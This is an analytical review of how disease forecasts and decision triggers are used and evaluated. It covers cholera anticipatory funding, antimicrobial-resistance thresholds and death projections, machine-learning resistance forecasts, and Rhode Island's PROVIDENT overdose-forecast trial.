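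The response times are good evidence that the money and plans allowed teams to move quickly. The evidence on outcomes is much weaker because there was no comparison group. Places meet the trigger when cases are unusually high, and some of those outbreaks would have subsided anyway. More testing can also lower the death rate among recorded cases by finding milder ones.

The scheme has continued through a national cholera crisis, and by February 2026 it had released money four more times, most recently for Haut-Lomami province, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action supports people at risk of a cholera outbreak*. The Star's *Worst DRC cholera outbreak in 25 years needs increased response* (2026) reports more than 71,800 suspected cases and over 2,000 deaths in the country in 2025. These totals show how small the grants are compared with the problem. They don't show that the scheme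 failed, because each grant covers only a few areas.

*A simulation-based policy analysis of anticipatory action for cholera outbreaks* (Loo, Rajah and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of the possible benefit of responding before an outbreak is declared. It models a hypothetical health zone of 540,000 people, where the trigger started the response on 25 October 2022, 50 days before the government declared an outbreak. Compared with waiting for the declaration, simulated infections were 24% lower after three months and 28% lower after six, but only 2% lower after 15 months, by which time the early measures had ended, immunity had faded and a second wave had arrived.

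Even the short-term benefit comes only partly from acting sooner, because the early response in the model also included rapid action around each case and the later response did not. Loo and colleagues also set the trigger at 15 cases a day, while OCHA describes an unusual number of cases over three weeks, so a small health zone could meet one condition and not the other. Agencies should publish the exact formula so that outsiders can check whether each release followed the rule.

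None of these releases depended on a disease forecast. Alcayna and colleagues reported in July 2025 that no humanitarian agency was yet using a funding trigger based on outbreak forecasts. The nearest equivalent is the Mozambican Red Cross's plan for cyclones. If the national weather service forecasts that a cyclone will make landfall within 72 hours with winds of 120 km/h or more, volunteers hand out soap, buckets and water-purification tablets to prevent cholera and other diarrhoeal diseases. A prototype called ENDCast has predicted dengue outbreaks in Colombia up to six months ahead and sorted them into four risk levels. An agency could release money when the risk moves from "low" to "medium", but it would first have to decide how many false alarms it would accept.

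### Fixed rules and thresholds that adapt

The main argument for a fixed rule is speed. Governments can be slow to declare an outbreak for political reasons, but with a trigger based on local case counts, officials can act without waiting for a declaration. A rule that officials agreed on before the outbreak is also harder to bend when it would hurt a business or region.

The argument against agreeing on triggers in advance is that conditions can change after the rule is set. Vietnam's dengue season peaked unusually early in 2022, with 63,220 cases in June. A month ahead, the forecasting system predicted the June peak correctly in only one province. The likely causes were a loss of immunity during the COVID-19 restrictions and a change in the dominant type of the virus, neither of which was in the model. An official who relied only on the trigger would have been unprepared.

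Thresholds can also become outdated as conditions change. In Austin, the share of COVID-19 inpatients who were in intensive care fell from 45% in March 2020 to 30% in August. At 45%, it takes 736 inpatients to fill 331 intensive-care beds, and at 30% it takes 1,103. When capacity fell to 200 beds in October, the number of inpatients needed to fill them dropped to 667. A fixed limit of 736 inpatients set in March would have been too strict by August and too lax by October.

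Bilinski draws three principles for triggers from earlier work with colleagues on COVID-19 risk measures. A trigger should predict an outcome that matters for policy, reflect the local consequences of false alarms and missed outbreaks, and change regularly and openly as new data arrive. For example, an agency could keep a fixed goal, such as staying within intensive-care capacity, and recalculate every month or quarter what level of admissions puts that goal at risk.

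Updating a threshold without such a goal can make it worse. Vietnam used to declare an outbreak when a commune's monthly cases exceeded the average for the same month over the previous three years. If a commune had 100, 100 and 700 cases in that month in those years, the threshold would be 300. A rise to 250 cases, two and a half times the normal level, would then not count as an outbreak, only because a recent epidemic had raised the average.

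Frequent changes also make a rule easier to manipulate. Someone who wants to avoid restrictions can call for a "technical update" just before the threshold is reached. To guard against this, an agency can set review dates in advance, publish the old and new thresholds together, and show when each would have triggered an alarm in the past. An emergency change between reviews should require a named person's signature and a written reason.

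Austin did not fully meet this standard. When the designers found in October 2020 that the thresholds were too high, the city delayed announcing the change until admissions began to rise because it feared undermining public trust. This still left time to prepare residents before the new thresholds were needed, and the delay may have avoided confusion. But for a time, the public dashboard showed thresholds that the city's advisers did not think were safe. A published rule for changing the thresholds would have let the city lower them at once without seeming arbitrary.

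## Forecasting antimicrobial resistance for treatment rules and national targets

Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive the drugs used against them. It usually changes over years rather than weeks, so officials have more time to act on a forecast than they do in an influenza season, but the forecasts are based on much less data. Decisions about when to stop recommending a drug and how much a country should spend on the problem depend heavily on future levels of resistance.

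### Why resistance is harder to forecast than an epidemic

Hospitals can count influenza admissions every week, but counting resistant infections takes a further laboratory test that many patients never have. The laboratory grows bacteria from a patient's sample and finds the lowest concentration of a drug that stops their growth, called the minimum inhibitory concentration. If this is above a set cut-off, the laboratory classes the infection as resistant.

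WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) estimates that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant. The estimate uses results that countries send to WHO's surveillance system, GLASS, which has poor coverage. *WHO's 2025 GLASS Report* (Knight) counts 104 countries that sent resistance data for 2023. According to *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*, 48% of countries sent nothing, and about half of those that reported lacked the systems to produce reliable data. Reliable figures therefore come from roughly a quarter of countries.

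Tested patients are also unrepresentative. Doctors are more likely to send a sample when a patient is in hospital or a first drug has failed, which makes resistance look more common than it is. The US surveillance project for gonorrhoea tests samples from the first 25 men with urethral infections each month at clinics in selected cities, so it includes no women.

Even the definition of resistance can change. *Local verification of ceftriaxone gradient strip MIC testing for Neisseria gonorrhoeae* describes one such change. In 2026 the US body that sets laboratory standards lowered the highest concentration of ceftriaxone, the main drug against gonorrhoea, at which the bacteria still count as susceptible from 0.25 to about 0.125 mg per litre. A forecaster who missed the change could mistake its effect for a real rise in resistance.

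Resistance usually changes little from one year to the next, so a model has to be very good to predict it more accurately than last year's figure does. Sudden jumps are the exception, and they are what officials most need to know about. In England and Wales, for example, resistance to the drug cefixime in gonorrhoea samples from men who have sex with men jumped to 12% in 2010 (65 of 543) and then fell again.

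Treatment policy also affects how fast resistance spreads, because using a drug gives resistant strains an advantage. *Resistance-minimising strategies for introducing a novel antibiotic for gonorrhoea treatment* simulated several ways to introduce a new drug. Resistance to the old drug reached 5% after 6.5 years when doctors kept the new one in reserve, and after 19.9 years when they gave every patient both drugs together. A resistance forecast therefore has to assume a treatment policy, which the official reading it may be about to change.

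### The 5% rule for gonorrhoea

Clinics usually diagnose gonorrhoea with a genetic test that doesn't show which drugs will work, so doctors give every patient the same recommended first-line drug. WHO advises countries to change that drug when at least 5% of tested samples are resistant or treatment fails in at least 5% of cases. Like Austin's alerts, this trigger uses observed data.

Riou, Althaus and colleagues (2023) explain in *Projecting the development of antimicrobial resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae* that the 5% resistance threshold comes from a goal of curing more than 95% of patients. If resistant infections always failed treatment and other infections never did, 5% resistance would mean a 95% cure rate. WHO included the threshold in its 2012 action plan on gonorrhoea. Unemo, Lahra and colleagues (2019), who run WHO's gonorrhoea surveillance, concede in *World Health Organization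 Global Gonococcal Antimicrobial Surveillance Program (WHO GASP)* that the evidence for 5% is limited. They note that others have suggested thresholds of 1% or 3% for groups in which the infection spreads quickly.

A single resistance threshold for changing treatment is unlikely to suit every place. *Optimizing Treatment of Antimicrobial-resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* (Roy, Wang and Meltzer, 2005) compared the costs of treating US women with ciprofloxacin, at $2 a dose, and ceftriaxone, at $10. Where fewer than 1% of women had gonorrhoea, ciprofloxacin with laboratory testing was cheapest even if 20% of infections were resistant. Where more than 13% had it, switching to ceftriaxone was financially worthwhile once resistance reached 3%. The prices are from 2001, but the pattern makes sense because when the infection is rare, most of the extra money is spent on women who don't have it.

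Countries have not always followed the rule, even when they could see without a forecast that resistance had passed 5%. In the United Kingdom, ciprofloxacin resistance had passed that level in women and in both groups of men by 2002, but the drug stayed in the guidelines until 2005, when 22% of samples were resistant, according to *Epidemiological Trends of Antibiotic Resistant Gonorrhoea in the United Kingdom*. China was much slower to drop the drug. *Twenty-five-year changing pattern of gonococcal antimicrobial susceptibility in Shanghai* reports that resistance in Shanghai passed 80% in 1997 and that ciprofloxacin remained a recommended treatment until 2007.

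US officials acted early on cefixime, dropping it as a first-line drug for gonorrhea before resistance reached 5% because resistance was rising. The decision didn't require a complicated model, but it is probably the clearest case of an expected trend in resistance changing a treatment guideline.

### What 20 resistant samples in 400 can show

Suppose a country tests 400 samples and finds 20 resistant, or 5%. If the samples are a random selection of infections, the 95% range for the true rate is about 3.3% to 7.6%. One fewer resistant sample would have put the result below the 5% threshold. Whether 20 is enough for a switch also depends on the wording of the rule, because some versions call for one at 5% and others only above 5%.

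The table shows how often a rule of "switch at 5% or more" would give the wrong answer by chance.

| Samples tested | 95% range when 5% are resistant | Chance of switching when the true rate is 4% | Chance of not switching when the true rate is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2–11.2% | 37% | 28% |
| 400 | 3.3–7.6% | 18% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 4.4–5.6% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

WHO's gonorrhoea programme aims for at least 100 samples per country per year. The United States tests about 5,000, but some countries test far fewer than 100. In 2016, Cambodia tested two samples for ceftriaxone resistance and Myanmar tested five. One resistant sample out of five would give a resistance rate of 20%.

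Testing more samples doesn't correct the bias that arises when some regions are overrepresented. Suppose 8% of infections are resistant in the capital and 3% elsewhere, and the capital has 20% of the country's infections but supplies 60% of the samples. The true national rate is 4%, but about 6% of the samples will be resistant, however many are tested. This is a realistic concern for England and Wales, where London has more of the participating clinics than any other region. An agency can correct for it by weighting each region's result by its share of infections, if it knows those shares.

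An agency could also state its rule as a probability. With no other information, 20 resistant samples in 400 mean roughly a 55% chance that the true rate is above 5%. Officials could then decide how sure they want to be before switching, by weighing the consequences of switching too early against those of switching too late. Pooling two years of data would also narrow the range of plausible rates, but would delay the response to a rapid rise in resistance.

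### Rules that use the trend as well as the level

*Adaptive guidelines for the treatment of gonorrhea* (Yaesoubi, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a better treatment rule could keep antibiotics effective for longer. It simulated 50 years of gonorrhoea among US men who have sex with men. In the model, doctors start with drug A and keep drug B for patients whose first treatment fails. When resistance to A crosses a threshold, B replaces it, and a last-resort drug, M, eventually replaces B.

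For each year of the simulation, the team calculated the share of successfully treated cases that A or B had cured. They added the 50 shares to get the two drugs' "effective life span", which would be 50 years if nobody ever needed M. The table shows the gain in life span over the current rule, which came without an increase in gonorrhoea cases.

| Rule | Tests a year | Gain in effective life span |
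|---|---|---|
| Switch above a fixed level, checked every quarter | 5,000 | 0.82 years |
| Switch above 10.1%, or after a rise of more than 1.6 percentage points | 5,000 | 0.83 years |
| Use both level and trend, checked every quarter | 10,000 | 0.94 years |

Under the rule in the second row, doctors would keep using the drug if resistance rose slowly, such as from 5% to 6% and then 7%. They would switch if it rose quickly, such as from 2% to 4%, although the current rule would not yet require a change.

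It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the trend, because the paper's methods describe the trend rule as annual and its abstract describes it as quarterly. Checking a fixed level every quarter did almost as well as the trend rule. If the trend rule was also quarterly, watching the trend added only 0.01 years to the gain from more frequent checks. If it was annual, the trend is a good substitute for quarterly data. As with Austin's alert system, the designers also tuned the rule to the model they tested it on.

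The trend rule needs many samples. A rise of 1.6 points is very unlikely to be due to chance if a country runs 5,000 tests a year. If it runs only 400, it would see a rise that large about one year in seven even if its true rate stayed at 5%, and would replace a drug unnecessarily, so copying the US thresholds would be a mistake for a country with a small laboratory network.

The exact threshold may not matter much. Yaesoubi and colleagues estimated that raising it from 5% would add about 15 cases a year per 100,000 men for each year added to the antibiotics' effective life span. That is about 0.3% of the 5,242 annual cases per 100,000 in their data. *Assessing thresholds of resistance prevalence* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later modelling study by an overlapping team, found that any threshold from 1% to 10% gave similar numbers of cases, costs and losses of health. A threshold of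 1–2% was best if a new antibiotic was on its way and laboratory tests could guide retreatment, but the benefit was small, and the arrival of the new drug made a much larger difference.

These models cover one population in one country and leave out vaccines and rapid resistance tests. Still, I think they suggest that choosing between a 4% and a 6% threshold matters less than avoiding delays like those in the United Kingdom and China, which let resistance rise far above 10%.

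### When ceftriaxone resistance might reach 5%

An agency that knew the threshold was five years away could start preparing a replacement drug. Riou and colleagues tried to estimate when resistance to ceftriaxone would reach the threshold in England and Wales, using data up to 2018. Only one of more than 19,000 samples had been resistant, so there was almost no trend in resistance to forecast from. But the concentration of ceftriaxone needed to stop the bacteria had been gradually rising.

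The team fitted two models. In the first, bacteria become resistant in one step. In the second, they do so gradually, and each treatment can move them one step closer to the cut-off. The team assumed in both that doctors would keep giving ceftriaxone to almost everyone.

| Chance of reaching 5% resistance by 2030 | Heterosexual men and women | Men who have sex with men |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model | 9% | 19% |
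| Gradual model | 82% | 93% |

The gradual model is more believable for ceftriaxone, because ceftriaxone resistance usually involves several mutations and the one-step model leaves out the drift. But the gradual model's 95% range for resistance among men who have sex with men in 2030 was wide, from 2.6% to 54.4%. The drift seems to have stopped soon after the data ended, and the surveillance programme found no resistant samples in 2020. Neither model included resistant strains arriving from abroad.

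An official who saw only one of these models would be badly misled about how certain the forecast is. The results support low-cost preparation that would help under either model, such as closer surveillance and trials of new drugs. They are too weak to justify dropping ceftriaxone in advance, especially since no licensed replacement was available when the study appeared.

### Two forecasts of deaths in 2050

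The best-known forecast is that antimicrobial resistance will kill 10 million people a year by 2050. The economist Jim O'Neill's review for the British government first published this number in 2014 and repeated it in its final report in 2016. In 2024 the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project published new forecasts in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024).

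GRAM gives two figures for deaths. Deaths "attributable" to resistance are those that would not have happened if the same infection had been treatable with the usual drugs. Deaths "associated" with resistance are all deaths from resistant infections, including the attributable ones and those that a treatable infection would also have caused.

| | O'Neill review | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | About 700,000 deaths a year | 1.14 million attributable deaths in 2021, within 4.71 million associated |
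| Deaths in 2050 | 10 million | 1.91 million attributable, within 8.22 million associated |
| Infections covered | Three types of bacteria, plus HIV, tuberculosis and malaria | 22 pathogens and 84 combinations of pathogen and drug |
| Main assumption | No global response, with large increases in resistance and infections | Past trends broadly continue |

O'Neill's 10 million was for deaths that resistance causes, so it is better compared with GRAM's 1.91 million, which is less than a fifth as many, than with its 8.22 million. Deaths also grow about 14-fold in O'Neill's forecast, but by only about two-thirds in GRAM's. Differences in the diseases they cover explain some of the gap, but O'Neill's number is best understood as a scenario of what could happen if things went very badly.

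The main published criticism of O'Neill's estimate is *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance* (de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth, 2016). It argues that nobody had reliable figures for the number of infections, the share that were resistant or the extra deaths that resistance caused, and that building future scenarios on such estimates is "of questionable utility". Because these three inputs are multiplied together, if each is 50% too high, the estimate of deaths will be more than three times the true figure. O'Neill's estimate also relied on European surveillance of bloodstream infections, which may not represent the rest of the world well.

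GRAM's data are far better, but the criticism still applies to some extent. For its earlier study, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), the project collected 471 million records and used statistical models to estimate the burden in countries that had no data, including many of the poorest, where it is probably highest. A forecast to 2050 adds 29 years of uncertainty about treatment, new drugs and the bacteria.

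Setting a budget requires a comparison of scenarios, so neither total is enough. Naghavi and colleagues compare scenarios and estimate that better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. This estimate is more useful than the headline figure because it identifies measures a government can fund, although a ministry would still need their cost and an estimate for its own country.

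### How the estimates entered the 2030 target

In September 2024, countries at the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on antimicrobial resistance. One of its targets is to cut deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030, from a baseline of 4.95 million in 2019. The baseline comes from GRAM, so the project's work clearly shaped how the target is expressed, but the figure is an estimate of past deaths rather than a forecast.

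GRAM's forecasts to 2050 appeared online ten days before the meeting, when governments had already been negotiating for months. That May, a series of papers in *The Lancet* had proposed a 10% cut in deaths. The forecasts could have helped persuade governments to sign, but they are very unlikely to be the source of the 10% target. O'Neill's figure of 10 million deaths a year may have had more influence, by keeping the subject in front of politicians for a decade. Showing that would take evidence from drafts, negotiating records or interviews.

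Counting citations wouldn't settle it, partly because people cite these numbers carelessly. A 2026 review, *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections*, gives the 10 million figure and then GRAM's forecast of a 69.6% increase, without mentioning that the two don't match. Arepyeva, Kuzmenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive modelling of the dynamics of antimicrobial resistance*, credit the GRAM forecast to WHO and describe the 8.22 million deaths as additional to the 1.91 million. Adding them would give about 10.1 million, which could be mistaken for confirmation of O'Neill's figure. Another recent paper cites de Kraker and colleagues' critique as a source for the 10 million.

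Measuring progress towards the target will be difficult. A 10% cut means about 500,000 fewer deaths, while GRAM's 95% range for 2019 ran from 3.62 to 6.57 million. The change between two years may be easier to estimate than the level in either, because some errors affect both. But changes in method can shift the estimates by more than the target cut. GRAM's later study estimated 4.71 million deaths for 2021. The drop from its earlier 2019 estimate is almost half of the required cut, although the target was not agreed until 2024. The two studies covered slightly different lists of pathogens, and the pandemic had changed how other infections spread. Anyone checking the target in 2030 should recalculate the 2019 figure with the method used for 2030.

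Progress towards a national target is hard to measure in a country with no laboratory data, because a global model estimates that country's resistance partly from other countries. The country could spend heavily and reduce resistance, yet see almost no change in its official estimate. Its first target should probably be to test enough patients to know its own rate.

### AI forecasts of resistance

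Machine-learning forecasts of national resistance rates are recent, and the most relevant one failed a basic comparison. *Forecasting Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance Trends Using Machine Learning* (Turja, 2026) used 2021–2023 WHO data from 44 countries to predict resistance one year ahead. The best model, which combines many small decision trees, had an average error of 6.13 percentage points. The paper originally reported this as an 85% improvement on a simple baseline.

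That baseline was extremely weak because it predicted the same resistance rate for every country, bacterium and drug. Mistakes in the data also meant that, for 8.7% of the test cases, the "previous year's" resistance given to the model was the number it was supposed to predict. Turja published a correction in September 2026. With the data fixed, the model's average error was 6.55 points, compared with 5.79 for repeating the previous year's value. The model kept an advantage only for the 13% of cases with no figure from the previous year.

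Turja also connected a language model to the forecasts so that officials could ask policy questions. In its answers to 25 test questions, every citation led to a real passage and every forecast figure matched the forecasting model's output. But that model was faulty, so the matching figures were flawed too. Checking a briefing against its source, as the earlier section on presentation recommends, can't catch such errors.

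Arepyeva and colleagues built models to predict antibiotic resistance in 82 Russian regions, using antibiotic sales from 2008 to 2022 and resistance data from 2013 to 2022, and put the models on a public website. For *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, about 67% of the best model's predictions of resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime were correct. The team tested the models on random subsamples of the data, so later years could help to predict earlier ones. These tests therefore don't show how well the models would forecast future years.

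The same team projected that the best mix of antibiotics would cut resistance by 15–20% over ten years, compared with a rise of 5–10% if current use continued. Officials should be cautious about this projection because, as in the earlier school-closure example, a pattern in past data may not show what a policy change would do.

*Prioritization of antimicrobial resistance surveillance of gram-negative pathogens* estimates resistance in countries that have no data, to show where surveillance is most needed. Its models explained 65–93% of the variation in results not used to fit them, depending on the bacterium and drug. *Surveillance-Driven Machine Learning for Prediction of Antimicrobial Susceptibility*, presented as a proof of concept, predicts which drugs will work against the bacteria in a sample. *Dynamic regression forecasting of carbapenem-resistant Klebsiella spp. based on carbapenem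 consumption* projected resistance at a hospital in Alexandria up to 2029 from data for 2020 to 2023. It used traditional statistical methods because they are transparent and suit short time series.

No health agency appears to have changed a treatment guideline or a budget because of any of these AI forecasts, which is reasonable on the current evidence. A country that has last year's figure should use it as its forecast until a model proves more accurate on years it was not trained on. Machine learning looks more promising for filling gaps in the data, both in Turja's corrected results and in the work on countries without surveillance, but estimates for countries with no data are also the hardest to check.

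## Testing whether a forecast changed decisions

An official can read a forecast, quote it in a meeting and act as it suggests even if the forecast didn't change the decision. For example, a hospital manager who brings in ten nurses after seeing a forecast of rising admissions may have already planned to hire them.

To measure a forecast's effect, an evaluator has to estimate what officials would have done without it. Suppose an agency sends a forecast to 20 counties, and 14 of them bring in extra staff and report using the forecast. In 20 similar counties that did not receive it, 12 bring in extra staff. The forecast probably changed about two decisions, not 14, though with so few counties a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

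A forecast can change a decision without the change appearing in the records. For example, a manager who was about to postpone operations may read a reassuring forecast and leave the schedule alone.

### Evidence that officials saw, considered and acted on a forecast

Each link between a published forecast and a better outcome needs its own evidence.

| Link | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
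| Seen | The agency emailed the forecast | Login records, or a list of who attended the briefing |
| Considered | Officials later say they used it | Minutes or an observer's notes that show people weighing it against their options |
| Acted on | The action fits the forecast | Officials changed a plan they had written down earlier, or acted differently from similar officials who had no forecast |
| Better outcome | Illness fell after the action | Illness fell more than in similar places without the forecast |

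Surveys of reported use mostly provide the weak kind of evidence for the second link. Sitting in on meetings is slower but much more informative. For *Barriers to Population Data Use in Overdose Fatality Reviews* (2026), Salvi, Holladay and colleagues sat in on meetings in Indiana, where local teams review individual overdose deaths and recommend ways to prevent more. A new state dashboard showed how many people who died of overdoses had recently been in an emergency department, an ambulance, jail or prison, or had collected certain prescriptions. It contained current data, not forecasts, but it had to compete for attention in meetings just as a forecast does.

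Two members of each team had taken a two-day course on the dashboard. A researcher then observed 26 meetings in 11 counties. The teams used the dashboard ten times, all in two of the meetings. On 114 other occasions they discussed a topic it covered without looking at the dashboard.

In two of the ten uses, someone only read the figures aloud. In four, the team discussed what might explain them, and in the other four it used them to make a recommendation. One team saw that 37% of the people who died of overdoses in its county had been booked into jail in the previous year, compared with 25% statewide. It recommended teaching people in jail how their drug tolerance changes by the time they are released, but this doesn't show whether anyone carried out the recommendation.

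Interviews with seven team members suggested that the teams were short of time and preferred detailed accounts of individual lives to statistics. The observer came from the group that built the dashboard, and their presence may have encouraged teams to use it, so teams may use it even less in ordinary meetings. Login records would have been a poor substitute for observation because one team's facilitator brought the figures as printouts.

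### Four ways to estimate what would have happened anyway

| Design | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise places | Places that a lottery chose to receive the forecast, and the other places | It needs many places, and staff may work in both groups |
| Hide predictions from some users | Warnings that users saw, and similar warnings that they did not see | Someone has to withhold a warning that may be right |
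| Compare before and after | The same place at different times | Other changes during the period can look like effects of the forecast |
| Trace documents | Officials' plans before the forecast and their decision after it | It covers one decision, and important conversations may leave no record |

An agency that can train only a few teams at a time can train them in groups and compare those that have started with those still waiting, so a lottery doesn't have to exclude anyone permanently. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. The Indiana project trained its teams in three waves between October 2024 and October 2025. The comparison is fairest if the order is random, because otherwise the most eager teams tend to go first.

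Withholding a forecast is easier to defend when nobody knows whether showing it would help and everyone still gets the usual surveillance data. Withholding a trusted warning of an imminent epidemic would be much harder to justify.

Before-and-after comparisons are easy to make but can be badly misleading. The State of Rhode Island's *Rhode Island Surpasses 2030 Goal as Overdose Deaths Continue to Decline* (2026) reports that overdose deaths in the state fell from 436 in 2022 to 329 in 2024 and 219 in 2025. Outreach groups there had access to a machine-learning forecast of overdose deaths from November 2021 to August 2024. Someone who looked only at the state's totals might credit the forecast with the 25% drop between 2022 and 2024.

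One state's opioid overdose death totals can't show what a forecast contributed, because deaths have fallen across the United States since 2023 and even researchers with national data disagree about why. Many people credit wider use of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, but Brown University's *Fewer overdoses, not increased naloxone use, may help explain decline in U.S* (2026) describes a study that found no increase in naloxone use relative to the number of overdoses as deaths fell.

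The evaluations of Austin's alerts, Mexico's dengue alarms and the cholera grants in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no randomised comparison, but Rhode Island's forecast was part of a randomised trial.

### The PROVIDENT trial

PROVIDENT tested whether neighbourhood-level predictions of overdose deaths would help outreach groups prevent overdoses. These groups face the same problem as an infectious-disease agency with a forecast and limited staff. The trial randomised places and hid some predictions.

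The forecast came from an ensemble of machine-learning models that used data on past overdoses, ambulance calls, prescriptions, census figures and local services. About every six months, it flagged the 20% of neighbourhoods with the highest predicted risk of overdose deaths over the next six months. The neighbourhoods were census block groups, which typically have 600 to 3,000 residents.

The state health department and the researchers agreed in advance that the fifth of neighbourhoods flagged by the model had to contain at least 40% of the state's overdose deaths and include at least one neighbourhood in every municipality. In later data, the flagged neighbourhoods contained 44.1% of deaths. Choosing the neighbourhoods with the most past deaths would have captured 36.2%, so the model did better than the obvious alternative, but not by a huge margin.

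Researchers randomly divided Rhode Island's 39 municipalities into two groups. They ran the model for the whole state but showed its predictions only for the first group. The dashboard's map showed neighbourhoods in the second group with cross-hatching instead. Both groups continued to get ordinary surveillance data and prevention services, so the trial tested what the forecast added to them.

The users worked for three organisations that provide most of the state's harm-reduction services, such as naloxone, clean needles and test strips for the opioid fentanyl. Each user signed an agreement not to share the predictions with the police, who could use a map of overdose risk to decide where to make arrests.

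All three organisations worked in both groups of municipalities, which complicates the comparison. An outreach worker who spent an extra afternoon in a flagged neighbourhood might have taken that time from a municipality in the other group. Overdoses could then look lower where the flags were visible even if they had not fallen across the state as a whole.

### What dashboard users looked at

In *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, Skinner, Neill and colleagues analysed 36 users' clicks on the map from November 2021 to July 2024. The table shows the share of flagged neighbourhoods that at least one user clicked on in each period.

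| Period | Flag visible | Flag hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Nov 2021–Jun 2022 | 91.6% | 52.2% | 1.67 (1.31–2.14) |
| 2: Jun–Nov 2022 | 28.7% | 10.3% | 2.20 (1.00–4.86) |
| 3: Nov 2022–Jul 2023 | 61.1% | 43.3% | 1.29 (0.93–1.78) |
| 4: Jul–Dec 2023 | 54.2% | 22.7% | 2.41 (1.50–3.86) |
| 5: Dec 2023–Jul 2024 | 31.5% | 32.9% | 0.97 (0.67–1.42) |

The adjusted ratio compares the chance of a click with and without a visible flag, after allowing for differences such as poverty, recent non-fatal overdoses and earlier clicks. A ratio of 1 means the flag made no difference.

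The first row shows that users clicked on 91.6% of the neighbourhoods whose flags they could see, and on 52.2% of those the model had flagged secretly. In the same municipalities as the secretly flagged neighbourhoods, they clicked on about a third of the unflagged ones. Early in the trial, users were therefore already drawn to many of the places the model would have recommended. Without the hidden predictions, an evaluator might have credited the forecast with nearly all the attention that flagged neighbourhoods received.

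Staff probably learned little from some of the flags. *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services* (Skinner, Goedel and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.9% of neighbourhoods were on the model's list in all six rounds of predictions, which is about 64 places, or two-fifths of each list. Another 18.7% were on the list in several rounds, and a forecast for one of these is more likely to surprise an experienced worker.

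The effect of the flags on clicks was clear in periods 1 and 4 and borderline in period 2. The apparent effect in period 3 could have been due to chance, and period 5 showed no sign of one. Skinner and colleagues describe an association in all five periods, which overstates their results. They suggest that the initial training increased interest at first, and that by the end some users were returning to neighbourhoods the model had previously flagged.

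The flags also seem to have shifted users' attention within municipalities without increasing it overall. In period 4, users clicked on about 10% of unflagged neighbourhoods where flags were visible, compared with about 23% where flags were hidden. Showing flags may lead people to neglect unflagged neighbourhoods. That is sensible if the model is right, but more than half of overdose deaths happened outside the flagged areas.

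The uncertainty intervals may be too narrow because the lottery assigned 39 municipalities, while the analysis compared hundreds of neighbourhoods, and the paper mentions no correction for similarities between neighbourhoods in the same municipality. The analysis also adjusted for earlier clicks, which removes part of the flag's effect if a flag in period 1 led someone to click and that click made another in period 2 more likely.

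Clicks are also weak evidence of action. A single click by one person over several months counted the same as daily use by a whole team. Users submitted surveys, which recorded local needs or planned activities, for only 84 of the 630 neighbourhoods they clicked on. Even a plan to visit a neighbourhood doesn't show that anyone went, or that they would have gone somewhere else without the flag.

### What outreach staff said

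The research team also held three focus groups with 15 staff between April and June 2022, about six months into the trial. In *Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers*, Gray, Krieger and colleagues (2025) report that some participants found the forecasts useful, while others preferred their own experience and information from clients.

One worker said of the maps of recent overdoses that the state health department published each month, "It doesn't really dictate where we outreach, we still go to the same places." The comment shows how staff can look at a map, value it and carry on as before, although it was not about the forecasting dashboard. Another worker liked it when the department's maps confirmed what the team already knew, which may be good for morale but doesn't change any decisions.

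In the best example of the dashboard affecting someone's work, a participant used it before visiting unfamiliar areas to look up the five places with the most foot traffic, based on mobile-phone data. The dashboard helped, but the overdose forecast may have played no part. An evaluation that counted logins would have recorded this as use of the forecast.

Participants in the same focus group noticed that the dashboard had already flagged a community with an unusual number of overdoses, and this increased their confidence in the dashboard. However, people remember a striking success more easily than the flagged neighbourhoods where nothing unusual happened.

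Staff also described burnout, a lack of computers and the strain of losing clients. The organisations received $200 an hour for attending training, up to $10,000 a year, and the researchers asked them to log in at least once every six months. A fourth organisation left the study before the focus groups. An agency that published a similar dashboard without payments, tablets or regular training would probably see less use than PROVIDENT did.

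In *An overdose forecasting dashboard for local harm-reduction response*, Krieger, Yedinak and colleagues (2025) tracked logins, surveys and training attendance throughout the trial. These are useful measures of engagement, but a record of outreach visits by date and neighbourhood would be much better evidence of whether staff acted on the flags.

### Whether the forecasts reduced overdoses

The trial's main outcome was the number of fatal and non-fatal overdoses per 10,000 residents over 2.75 years, according to its registration (NCT05096429), as reproduced on the website Syfrah. The researchers posted results to the registry on 9 April 2026. Brandon Marshall, who led the trial, was due to discuss its findings two weeks later in an Australian webinar, according to NDARC's announcement, *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026).

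Neither Syfrah's copy nor the announcement gives the outcome figures. The registry's own page would not open, and a search found no journal article that reports the figures. Until someone checks them in the registry, it is too early to cite PROVIDENT as evidence that forecasts do or don't prevent overdoses.

The combined total of fatal and non-fatal overdoses can hide a fall in deaths, so the results for deaths are worth reading separately. If outreach workers hand out more naloxone, some people survive overdoses that would have killed them, but the total stays the same.

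The definition of a non-fatal overdose also differs from the original plan. The trial's published protocol, *Preventing Overdose using Information and Data from the Environment (PROVIDENT)*, specified emergency-department visits, while the registry entry specifies ambulance calls. The change may have a good practical reason, but readers should check whether the researchers made it before they saw any results. Ambulance calls could even rise if outreach workers persuaded more people to phone for help.

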